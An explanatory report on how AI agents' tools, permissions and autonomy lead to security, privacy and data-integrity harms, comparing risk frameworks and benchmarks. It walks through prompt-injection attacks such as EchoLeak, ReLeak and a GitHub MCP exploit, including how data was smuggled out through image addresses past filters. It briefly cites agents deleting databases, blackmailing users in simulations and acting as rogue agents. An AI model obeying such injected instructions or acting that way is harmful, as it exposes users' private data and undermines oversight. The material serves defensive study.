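# How the capabilities of AI agents lead to security, privacy and data-integrity harms

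## What can an AI agent do that a chatbot cannot, and which harms are at issue?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses and uses tools to carry out a task. The tools may search the web, edit files, query a database, send email or run programs. A plain chatbot only returns text, and nothing further happens until a person acts on it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives everyday examples of the difference: a language model alone can draft a letter or recommend a stock, while an agent can send the letter and place the trade. Many products called chatbots now include search or data-analysis tools, which blurs the boundary, but the distinction between producing text and taking action still holds.

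Because an agent can act, a model's mistakes, or other people's manipulation of it, can give someone unauthorized access to a system, expose private information to the wrong person, or delete data or make it unreliable. How these harms happen depends on how the agent works.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that a language model never runs anything itself. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, does that. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools, with the form of input each one accepts. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of those tools with particular inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies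 without a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model responds by calling the shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. Some rounds later, the model produces a short message saying that the diagram is in place. That message ends the loop, but the main output is the changed file on the user's disk. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the loop itself doesn't require a person to look at any of them.

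The model can only request an action, so the harness is a natural place to refuse a call, ask the user first or keep a record. But an application's developer does not always control the harness. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call after it has finished.

The result of every tool call also goes back into the prompt, which puts text by strangers next to the user's own instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats instructions hidden in content it reads as if the user had given them. They can be hidden in an email or a web page, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Ordinary errors can spread through the prompt too. If the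 model misreads the result of one call, the next call builds on the misreading, and a small error can become a large one over a chain of calls.

### Tools, capabilities, permissions and autonomy

The software developer Simon Willison defines a tool as a function that the harness offers to the model. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), a report by the American standards agency NIST on a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by purpose. Some tools, such as search engines, let the model perceive its surroundings. Others, such as calculators, help it reason. Action tools change something outside the model, and their share of tool use has grown quickly. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools in a form that any compatible agent can use.

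A capability is a kind of action that an agent can take by itself with its tools, such as running code or changing files. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, uses a similar definition. Khoo, Foo and Lee prefer capabilities to tools as the unit of analysis because the two do not match up one to one. Four competing search products all give an agent the same capability, searching the internet. A single MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. A shell tool is a more extreme case because the commands it runs can read files, delete them and contact other computers.

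Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or through code execution if it has the right access tokens. If an administrator removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser logged in, ChatGPT can still reach the files.

Permission is what the agent's accounts, credentials and settings allow it to access or change. Two agents with the same tool can have very different permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security community's list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models, describes a tool that is meant to read one person's documents but logs in with a privileged account that can open everyone's. A user could not tell this from the tool's purpose. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task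 needs.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that enforces part of that rule by limiting which files, programs and networks running code can reach. Its coverage needs checking because it may not extend to all of the agent's tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own safeguards.

Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person. Stein argues that configuration, not tools, determines this, since the same coding agent can stop for confirmation or carry out a long series of actions from one prompt. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes separate settings for permission and autonomy. The sandbox mode determines which files Codex can change and whether its commands can use the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. An agent can therefore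 have narrow permission and high autonomy, working inside one folder without ever asking, or it can have access to the whole machine but pause before every unfamiliar command. Khoo and colleagues blur the line between capability and autonomy slightly by including the word "autonomously" in their definition of a capability. An agent that needs approval before each deletion still has a deletion tool and permission to delete, so if the user approves without reading, nothing else prevents the deletion.

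OWASP traces damaging actions to much the same causes, which it calls excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. OWASP (2026) ranks Excessive Agency third in the newest edition of its list, which it checked against thousands of real incidents.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long classified harms by which property of information they damage. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) lists three such properties, with definitions taken from American law. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised disclosure, integrity is protection against improper change or destruction, and availability means that people can get at information and use it when they need to. One act can damage more than one of these. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database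 damages integrity, because the information is destroyed, and availability, because the sales staff can no longer use it.

Privacy loss is a loss of confidentiality in which personal or confidential information is exposed to someone not entitled to it. An integrity failure is the deletion, alteration or fabrication of data or software to the point where nobody can rely on it. This definition is slightly wider than the 2004 standard's, which counts only *unauthorised* modification or destruction. The difference matters for agents because a bookkeeping agent may be authorised to edit a ledger and still fill a column with invented figures. The ledger is wrong whether or not those figures count as authorised. NIST's own later guidance on data integrity mentions honest mistakes alongside ransomware and malicious insiders.

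The main definition in NIST's glossary entry *security incident* covers any occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under that definition, every privacy loss and nearly every integrity failure would also be a security incident, so the term would not distinguish a break-in from a misdirected email. For tracing causes, it is more useful to limit the term to events in which someone or something enters, uses or disrupts a system, account or network without authorisation. An agent that sends a salary file to the wrong colleague would then have caused a privacy loss but not a security incident.

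Even so, the categories overlap, and one kind of harm often leads to another. For example, the exposure of a password is a privacy loss. When the thief logs in with it, that is a security incident, which may lead to more exposed data or to deleted files. NIST therefore requires password files to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive information on the system. Agents add more credentials to protect, since they identify themselves to other services with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that anyone who steals such a key can impersonate the agent, and that software that looks for abnormal behaviour may not detect it.

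Damage to data can also help an intruder later. The same guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and investigators lose records they might need to reconstruct an attack.

That scenario is invented, but some harms from agents are realised, meaning that a real party suffered them, and others are demonstrated, meaning that researchers have shown them to be possible in a test. Stein reports that mistakes by agents in actual use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and that agents have blackmailed their users in simulations. A test can show that a mechanism works under the test's conditions, but not how often those conditions arise elsewhere.

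### One misread email

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model reads its user's mail. A colleague has written, "Once Dana has approved the salary review, send it to the team leads and clear out the drafts folder." Dana has not approved it, but the model misreads the opening words and acts as though she had. This error requires no attacker, and OWASP lists simple model error among the common triggers of damaging actions.

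If the assistant can only summarise, the user reads a false statement that Dana has approved the review and that it is ready to go out. At worst, the user believes this and sends the file. A chatbot could do the same damage with the same sentence. But the file goes out only if the user sends it, and the user knows the office, may remember that Dana is on leave, and can open the original email.

An assistant that can also send mail sends the review itself. With one tool call, it has disclosed everyone's pay to the team leads, in a version nobody has approved, and the sender cannot count on getting it back. The developer may never have meant to let the assistant send mail. OWASP describes an assistant for summarising mail whose developer chose an off-the-shelf extension that also included functions for sending. It suggests an extension that can only read, a login with read-only permission,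 or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. The last option lets the user stop a mistaken message, but only if they read the drafts, and repeated requests for approval can tire users. OpenAI gives reducing "approval fatigue" as one reason for having a sandbox, so that users need not confirm every low-risk command.

If the assistant can run commands with its user's permissions, it can also carry out the second half of the sentence and delete the drafts folder. If the folder is on a shared drive, this also deletes colleagues' work, perhaps including the copy Dana was still correcting. The deletion is an integrity failure, and also a loss of availability until someone restores a backup, if one exists. A command with the wrong folder name can erase or overwrite anything the user could, including files unrelated to salaries or email.

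The difference in possible harm between a chatbot and an agent grows when an attacker writes the email. A prompt injection can make an assistant that only summarises email mislead its user. In OWASP's scenario, an assistant that can also send email searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. An agent that can run commands may also install malicious software, which the Australian Signals Directorate mentions as an outcome for agents that monitor email. This adds a security harm to the loss of privacy, because someone else can now use the machine.

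The model and its mistake are the same in each case, so the difference in the worst outcome comes entirely from the tools and permissions. The comparison identifies the worst possible outcomes, but not how often a model would misread such a sentence or how often a misreading would lead to the worst case. It also shows why a user's own permissions are a poor default for an assistant. People accumulate access over years for every part of their job, but summarising their mail requires only read access to one mailbox.

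## How do published frameworks link capabilities to harms?

Several organisations have tried to set out how an agent's capabilities lead to harms, so that developers can look up what might go wrong instead of starting from nothing. The framework built most directly around capabilities is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Khoo and colleagues designed it for central governance teams, which have to judge many agents that other people built. Khoo and colleagues consider a common alternative, threat modelling (working through how an attacker might approach a system), too complex for developers without security training. Singapore's national guidance on agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

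### Sources, failures and hazards

In ARC, a risk can come from a component, the design or a capability. The components are the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. The design covers how several agents work together, which roles and permissions they have, and how well people can monitor and trace what they do. Every agent has components and a design, so these risks form a baseline for all systems. Capabilities vary between agents, and Khoo and colleagues use them to decide which systems need more scrutiny.

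One framework lists thirteen capabilities in three groups. The cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating work to other agents and choosing tools. The interaction capabilities are conversing with users, handling images and sound, sending official communications, carrying out business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer through its screen, and calling other software through programming interfaces. The operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing systems. The groups do not indicate how dangerous a capability is, since conversing with users and carrying out business transactions both count as interaction.

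A source of risk does no harm until something fails, and ARC describes three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal without anyone's interference. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* gives the invented example of a customer service agent that refunds every complaint because its designers measure it by how many complaints it resolves. In external manipulation, an attacker misleads the agent, for instance with a prompt injection in an email. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent depends on breaks or is compromised. GovTech describes a customer database that keeps timing out while an agent works through a hundred requests, which causes failed transactions and inconsistent data. The model may have made no mistake in that case, so a better model would not prevent the failure.

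In ARC, a hazard is the result of a failure, and hazards fall into nine categories. Four concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access management. The other five concern safety: criminal activity, discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation. These categories do not correspond exactly to security incidents, privacy loss and integrity failures. The data category includes both the exposure of personal information, which is a privacy loss, and the corruption of files, which is an integrity failure. Invented figures in a ledger, another integrity failure, would probably count as misrepresentation, which ARC classes as a safety hazard.

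### How an entry in the register comes about

Each entry in ARC's register of possible risks combines a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard. For example, an agent that can manage files and data may itself fail and flood a database with needless queries, which is a hazard to the application and its underlying infrastructure. If an attacker plants instructions in a file that the same agent opens, the failure mode is external manipulation and the possible hazards are much wider. The register lists these risks separately because limiting the rate of queries helps with the first, while scanning unknown files helps with the second.

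The framework by Khoo and colleagues has twenty sources of risk, made up of thirteen capabilities, four components and three parts of the design. Combining these with three failure modes and nine hazards would give 540 combinations, many of them meaningless. Instructions, for example, can't malfunction in the way a database can. Khoo and colleagues suggest that organisations keep only the risks that academic research or an industry case supports.

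The register lists what could go wrong in principle. To decide which risks matter for a particular system, a team scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The same failure can score very differently depending on how the system is used. For example, an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. The team also sets a minimum for both scores, called the relevance threshold, and must apply controls to every risk that reaches it, so a cautious organisation sets a low threshold.

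### Researcher and Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues apply the procedure to two hypothetical agents. One of them, Researcher, plans a line of research, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities (planning, conversation and internet search), together with the baseline, give it 38 applicable risks. The company in the example sets its threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through a malicious website exceeds both thresholds. It scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent can cause harm beyond the system itself, and 5 for likelihood, because the attack has worked in several real cases and requires no access to the system. After the scoring, 10 risks remain, with 17 associated controls.

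Vibe Coder builds a small web application from a user's description, runs it, and puts it on a staging server for testing before public release. It has Researcher's capabilities and can also choose among tools, run code, manage files and data, and manage systems. Its 48 applicable risks are narrowed to 25 relevant ones.

The extra capabilities may not explain all of the difference between 10 and 25. Vibe Coder's company sets its likelihood threshold at 3, not 4, so its total can include risks that Researcher's company would have dismissed. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they publish full scores only for Researcher, so readers can't recompute Vibe Coder's total with a threshold of 4. The one Vibe Coder score they give, for overwriting or deleting database tables, is 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which would pass under either threshold.

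The risk totals before scoring are a better guide because the threshold does not affect them. Researcher has three capabilities and 38 risks in total, while Vibe Coder has seven capabilities and 48 risks. Khoo and colleagues remark that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. This fits the totals only if the agents share 28 baseline risks, leaving 10 capability risks for Researcher and 20 for Vibe Coder. Going from three capabilities to seven therefore doubled the capability risks but raised the total by only about a quarter.

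### The register has changed since

These totals belong to an older edition of the register. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* now has 88 controls and 46 risks, fewer than the 48 listed as applicable to Vibe Coder. Two of Researcher's ten relevant risks are numbered 53 and 54, which no longer exist in the register, and Khoo and colleagues kept those numbers in the version they published in July 2026. An earlier edition from 2025 was longer, with 21 entries in GovTech's *Baseline Risks* and 45 in its *Capability Risks*. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an outside listing of the December 2025 version, also has 46 risks but has 108 controls, probably because it counts a control once for each risk it applies to.

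Matching the two agents' capabilities to the current register gives 28 applicable risks for Researcher and 37 for Vibe Coder. An appendix by Khoo and colleagues also has 28 rows for Researcher, nine of which reach the threshold. Capabilities account for 10 of Researcher's risks and 19 of Vibe Coder's, so Vibe Coder still has almost twice as many capability risks, as it did in the earlier edition.

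The nine extra risks are also different in kind. Six of Researcher's ten capability risks concern the content of its text, such as invented facts or offensive language, and Vibe Coder shares those six. Vibe Coder's additional capabilities add the risks of misused tools, faulty or malicious code, deleted files, exposed records, and misconfigured or overloaded systems. Almost all of these can lead to a security incident, a privacy loss or an integrity failure. This gives some support for distinguishing agents that act from agents that mostly write, although it reflects only the judgment of GovTech's experts.

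The shorter register also dropped the 2025 edition's entry for agents that send personal or sensitive data in official communications, which is roughly what the email assistant did with the salary review. GovTech's *For AI Developers* tells developers to count autonomous email as official communication, but the current entries for that capability cover only inaccurate promises and confusion about whether a person or an agent wrote the message. A team using the current list would have to find the leak under another heading, such as access to files.

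### The case for capabilities over tools

Besides the mismatch between tools and capabilities, Khoo and colleagues have a practical reason for basing rules on capabilities. New tools and MCP servers appear so quickly that rules for each one would soon be out of date, inconsistent with each other and stricter than necessary. A list of capabilities changes more slowly, and it lets an organisation apply lighter rules to simple agents and concentrate on powerful ones. Khoo and colleagues also think that people without technical training find it easier to reason about actions than about tools. For example, a hospital manager may know nothing about a particular database connector but can judge what would happen if an agent deleted patient records.

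The argument against regulating tool by tool is convincing. The claim that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier" is weaker. An agent that can only manage data, but does so with an administrator's login, could do far more damage than Researcher with its three capabilities. A team can use the number of capabilities to judge how many kinds of failure to consider, but the size of each failure depends on the agent's permissions and the value of the data.

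Developers can also easily miss some of an agent's capabilities. GovTech recommends listing the functions a system performs and comparing them with the thirteen capabilities. This works when the agent has narrow tools, but if it has a shell, a developer who lists only the intended functions could leave out internet access or file deletion.

### Tools, threats and harms as alternatives

ARC's definition of file and data management is so broad that reading a file and deleting it count as the same capability. NIST separates them in one of its tool taxonomies. Participants in the workshop it ran with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) proposed seven ways of classifying tools, two of which became full taxonomies. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The other is a grid of access patterns, combining what the tool may do (only read, write within limits,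 or write freely) with whether the agent works in a trusted environment or encounters untrusted material such as the open internet. A deep research agent only reads, but it reads untrusted pages. A coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely. An agent that operates a whole computer can write freely and also encounters untrusted material.

In some ways, this grid is better for predicting harms than a list of capabilities. An agent that can only read a file can't delete it, though it may still expose the contents if it has a way to pass them on. Outsiders can attempt a prompt injection through untrusted material. ARC handles permissions as part of an agent's design and again in the scoring, so two agents with very different access to the same database start with the same capability risks. Participants also suggested sorting tools by risk, taking into account how severe an action's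 effects are, whether they last and whether anyone can reverse them. NIST did not develop this into a taxonomy, and notes that it would depend on the conditions of deployment. ARC leaves each team to account for those conditions in its scores.

OWASP, the security community behind the Excessive Agency entry, published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 that starts from threats. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, as listed by Giskard (2025), are goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The entries differ in kind. Goal hijack is a way for an attacker to take control, unexpected code execution is close to a capability, and a cascading failure is a way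 for a fault to spread.

The mixture matters little when security teams use the list as a checklist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses the ten entries as a searchable index of mechanisms, and each of the 451 records within the list's scope fits at least one entry. The registry does not treat the entries as a measure of severity or real-world risk. But the categories are loose enough for experts to apply them differently. The registry defines a rogue agent as one that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authority. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reads the same entry as requiring an agent that keeps operating undetected across an environment, so it excludes the entry for a single coding agent. A coding agent that deleted a database it had no authority to touch would therefore be a rogue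 agent under the registry's definition but not under the narrower one.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) praises OWASP's lists for turning scattered research into categories that teams can test, but finds them too coarse about how attacks appear in practice and hard to translate into controls. On privacy, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates OWASP's wider guidance on agents as moderate in covering data leakage, because its access controls only partly cover data that leaves in a continuous stream or as numerical representations of text.

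*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises flat lists of risks for mixing causes, such as prompt injection, with results, such as unauthorised access. Its taxonomy gives each unsafe agent run separate labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the real-world harm that followed. For example, the source might be a web page with hidden instructions, the failure an action without the user's consent, and the harm the exposure of personal data. ARC has a similar structure, but it traces harms to parts or abilities of the system, such as internet access, while *AgentDoG* often traces them to whatever introduced the danger, such as the web page. *AgentDoG*'s source label is useful for diagnosing a failure but does not show a developer which capability to remove.

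*AgentDoG* has ten categories of harm, including financial loss, physical injury and unfair treatment. Privacy has its own category, while security and system integrity share one that covers compromised accounts, altered configurations and unreliable infrastructure. Lost business records don't clearly fit any category. They might count as financial harm, or as the harm that follows when an agent does its job badly. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) added a category for destructive changes to a coding agent's workspace, and a category of harm for problems with compliance, law and auditing. Each unsafe run still gets only one main harm label, so if an agent leaked a database and then deleted it, that label would cover either the leak or the deletion.

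Researchers have used these categories to test whether a monitoring model can spot an unsafe agent run and label it correctly. The main benchmark has 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe. Its developers also used the categories to generate the runs, so the benchmark can show that a monitor recognises these categories, but not that agents fail in these ways in ordinary use.

### The links in one table

The table sorts entries from ARC and OWASP by the three harms. The RISK numbers come from the current ARC register, as Khoo and colleagues print it, and the ASI numbers come from OWASP's list, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises. Neither framework uses these three categories, so each entry's placement is an interpretation of its wording.

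| Capability | Security incident | Privacy loss | Integrity failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation | Weak access checks let an attacker use a tool's sensitive functions (RISK-004) | A tampered tool leaks what it receives (RISK-006) | A tool accepts malformed input and corrupts data (RISK-007) |
| Code execution | Vulnerable or malicious code gives an intruder access (RISK-040, ASI05) | Malicious code leaks data (RISK-040) | Faulty code puts bugs into working software (RISK-039) |
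| File and data handling | Instructions hidden in a file redirect the agent (RISK-044, ASI01) | The agent passes sensitive records to the wrong person (RISK-043) | The agent overwrites or deletes files without instruction (RISK-041) |
| Web access | Instructions hidden in a web page cause unauthorised actions (RISK-034, ASI01) | An agent browsing under the user's login discloses confidential pages (RISK-037) | Inaccurate web content ends up in the agent's work (RISK-035) |
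| Planning | A plan includes an insecure step (RISK-020) | No specific entry | A plan ignores the user's constraints and leads to wrong changes (RISK-019) |

Some of these links are much more direct than others. Deleting a needed file is an integrity failure in itself, but a plan causes harm only when the agent uses another capability to carry it out. ARC's planning entries cover insecure or incorrect actions in general, and the table applies them to particular harms. The entries for tool invocation come from ARC's baseline because ARC treats weaknesses in tools as component risks and lists only choosing the wrong tool or using a tool incorrectly as a capability risk. ARC lists the entry about browsing while logged in (RISK-037) under computer use, not internet search. Prompt injection appears in more than one row because both files and web pages can carry it.

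### What the links rest on

Khoo and colleagues support each risk with a real example or an academic study. This evidence shows that a link between capability and harm is possible, but usually not how often the harm occurs or how much the capability contributes to it. Its quality also varies. In the 2025 edition, GovTech cited a Substack essay for the risk that agents make plans without common sense. For the deletion of database tables, it cited a paper on attacks against web applications that use language models. The Vibe Coder example instead relies on a news report of an accident in which a coding tool from Replit wiped a customer's database. Both the attacks and the accident justify including the risk, but they call for different defences.

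The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. Khoo and colleagues give deletion by Vibe Coder a likelihood of 4 out of 5, but say such failures are relatively rare and not easy to reproduce. Another assessor could give the same facts a 2, which would put the risk below the threshold. The likelihood of 5 for prompt injection through websites is based on successful demonstrations, not on how often agents encounter pages that contain such attacks.

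*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025), a later paper by the same team, presents software that reads a description of an agent, or its code, and proposes capabilities, risks and scores for a person to check. In a small pilot inside their organisation, participants rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them found that it more than halved the time needed. The accuracy rating reflected whether the proposals looked right to participants, one of whom noticed that the software had missed a capability of his system. The pilot tested the procedure, but even a perfect match between the software's proposals and the register would not show that the register is right about which capabilities cause harm.

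Both papers list empirical validation of the risks and controls as future work. One approach would be to run the same agent on the same tasks and against the same attacks, with and without a given capability, and count the harms in each condition. Testing capabilities one at a time would still miss risks that arise from two or more capabilities together. Khoo and colleagues treat these as residual risk, which each team must assess after applying the controls. A team might therefore score web access and file access separately, find both acceptable, and overlook that a malicious page could make the agent send the files out.

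## How do web access and connected accounts lead to loss of private data?

An agent that can browse the web and open its user's accounts can send private data to a stranger without anyone breaking into those accounts. Researchers have mostly studied leaks through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, without ever using the agent.

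For private data to leak this way, the agent must read content that an outsider can write, the model must treat part of that content as instructions, the agent must have access to private data, and some channel must carry the data out.

### What supplies each link

An attacker's text can reach an agent through web access or through any connected account that accepts material from outside. Email is the easier route for the attacker, because anyone who knows a person's address can send text to that person's inbox, whereas a malicious web page works only if the right agent visits it.

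The second link comes from the model, whatever tools it has. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything an agent reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The model can't reliably judge from an instruction's origin whether to obey it. Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, that nobody can separate the two as strictly in ordinary language. In an email, "please send me the figures by Friday" is information when the user wants a summary, but it becomes a task when the user asks the agent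 to deal with the email.

An agent that logs in to connected accounts as its user can usually access far more data than its current task requires.

The fourth link is easy to see if the agent can send email, but harder to see if it only reads the web. To load a page, a program sends a request to the server that holds it, and the web address in that request can include extra text. An attacker who owns the server can read that text. Willison counts any tool that can make such a request as a possible way out for stolen data, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can also send data out this way. NIST classes a deep research agent as read-only in its grid of access patterns, which is accurate in that the agent doesn't change files, but every page request also sends data out.

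A single product can give an agent several of the capabilities an attack needs. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public bug reports, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. Anyone could file a bug report, so an attacker could write instructions in one for the agent to copy private data into a proposed change, and then read the data there.

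The attack works only if all four links hold. The chance of a leak is the chance that the agent reads the malicious text, multiplied by the chance that the model then obeys it, and so on along the chain. If any of these chances is zero, no leak can happen. Better training can lower the chance that a model obeys, but nobody has brought it to zero. Removing a capability can reduce the chance for one of the other links to zero, provided that the agent has no other route to the same data or outside server.

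### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together. He assumes that every model is prone to following instructions in the content it reads, so he doesn't list this as a separate condition. He considers the 95% detection rate that some attack filters claim a failing grade in web security.

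Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Action tools change state. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must have supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

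Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot only processes mail from trusted senders, it never reads the instructions. If it runs in a test environment without real mail, it has no private data to forward. If it can only send mail to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft, the private data does not reach the attacker.

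Each of these versions gives up something that people want from an email assistant. The first would ignore a message from a new client, and the second could not manage a real inbox. The third keeps the most useful functions but depends on an accurate list of recipients or, as Meta acknowledges, on a user who doesn't approve blindly.

The properties can also change during a task. Meta suggests that an agent could first search the internet without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with its external communication disabled. Any malicious instructions from the first stage may still be in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds.

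The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can edit a customer database, but has no way to send anything out. It lacks the full trifecta, yet a malicious page could still cause it to delete records. Meta's version covers this case because C includes changing state.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison identified a different gap in Meta's rule. The rule treats an agent without sensitive access as safe even if it can both process untrustworthy input and change state, but such an agent can still do harm. Meta's own example is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, and a malicious page might get it to submit false or abusive ones. A team could avoid the problem by counting every system the agent can change as sensitive, but then the combination Meta allows would hardly ever occur. Willison admits that an exception for this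 combination would make the rule less simple.

Neither scheme covers an agent that leaks data by mistake. Meta explicitly excludes agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges from the scope of its Rule of Two, and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. An agent that can access private data and send data out, but reads only trusted material, satisfies the rule and can still send a file to the wrong person.

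### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's research. Copilot answers questions about a company's work by retrieving relevant emails and files and adding them to the model's prompt. The attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions, written to look like normal business correspondence.

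The attack took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions in the email and put private details into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

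Copilot could not send email by itself, but its chat window loaded images automatically, which gave it a means of external communication. A developer who compared Copilot's tools with Willison's list might have missed this. Anyone looking for outward channels therefore has to check the harness and the user interface as well as the tools the model can call.

Microsoft filtered incoming content for injected instructions, removed external links from answers, and used a browser rule to limit the addresses from which images could load. Aim's demonstration got past all three safeguards. They were designed to recognise and block bad content or destinations, but Copilot could still read outsiders' emails alongside internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating these emails and files more firmly. They report that Microsoft introduced options to keep external communications out of Copilot's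 context in some situations, though its answers may then miss relevant information.

Aim reported the problem privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attackers using EchoLeak, and nobody has documented harm to a customer, so the harm is demonstrated but not realised. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That is fair in that Copilot was a widely used commercial product, but the only known attack was by Aim's researchers.

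They understate the earlier evidence when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen the same kind of data theft demonstrated, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, Google Bard and Amazon Q.

The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a deleted database, because a company would probably notice missing records within days. An employee affected by EchoLeak would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image, and the hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the email. Microsoft could check its own servers for signs of the attack, but customers had little chance of detecting it from their screens.

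### The same product, eighteen months later

Vendors fixed almost all of the cases on Willison's list promptly, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. That stops the particular attack, but if the model still follows hidden instructions, an attacker only needs another channel. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click leaks that the security company Cato Networks had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three again began with an email.

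AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks that could send private data out of Copilot without a click from the user. The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. The finding is more worrying than EchoLeak in one respect, because Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outbound traffic, and the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three leaks between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no attacks on real users.

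ReLeak is good evidence that closing channels one at a time had not solved the underlying problem in this product, but it doesn't show how often anyone tries such attacks. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents this way, but that is little evidence of how many people have lost data to these tools.

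### How researchers measure resistance

Benchmarks add to case studies by estimating how often an attack succeeds. *InjecAgent*, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 test cases in which a tool returns content containing malicious instructions. Some of these instructions are meant to harm the user directly, and others to steal private data. An agent built on GPT-4 followed them in 24% of cases, and in nearly twice as many when the researchers used stronger wording.

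*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, also measures whether the agent remains useful. This matters because an agent that refused to read any email would resist every injection but be useless as an assistant. The benchmark has 97 benign tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate detector for injected instructions reduced this to 8%.

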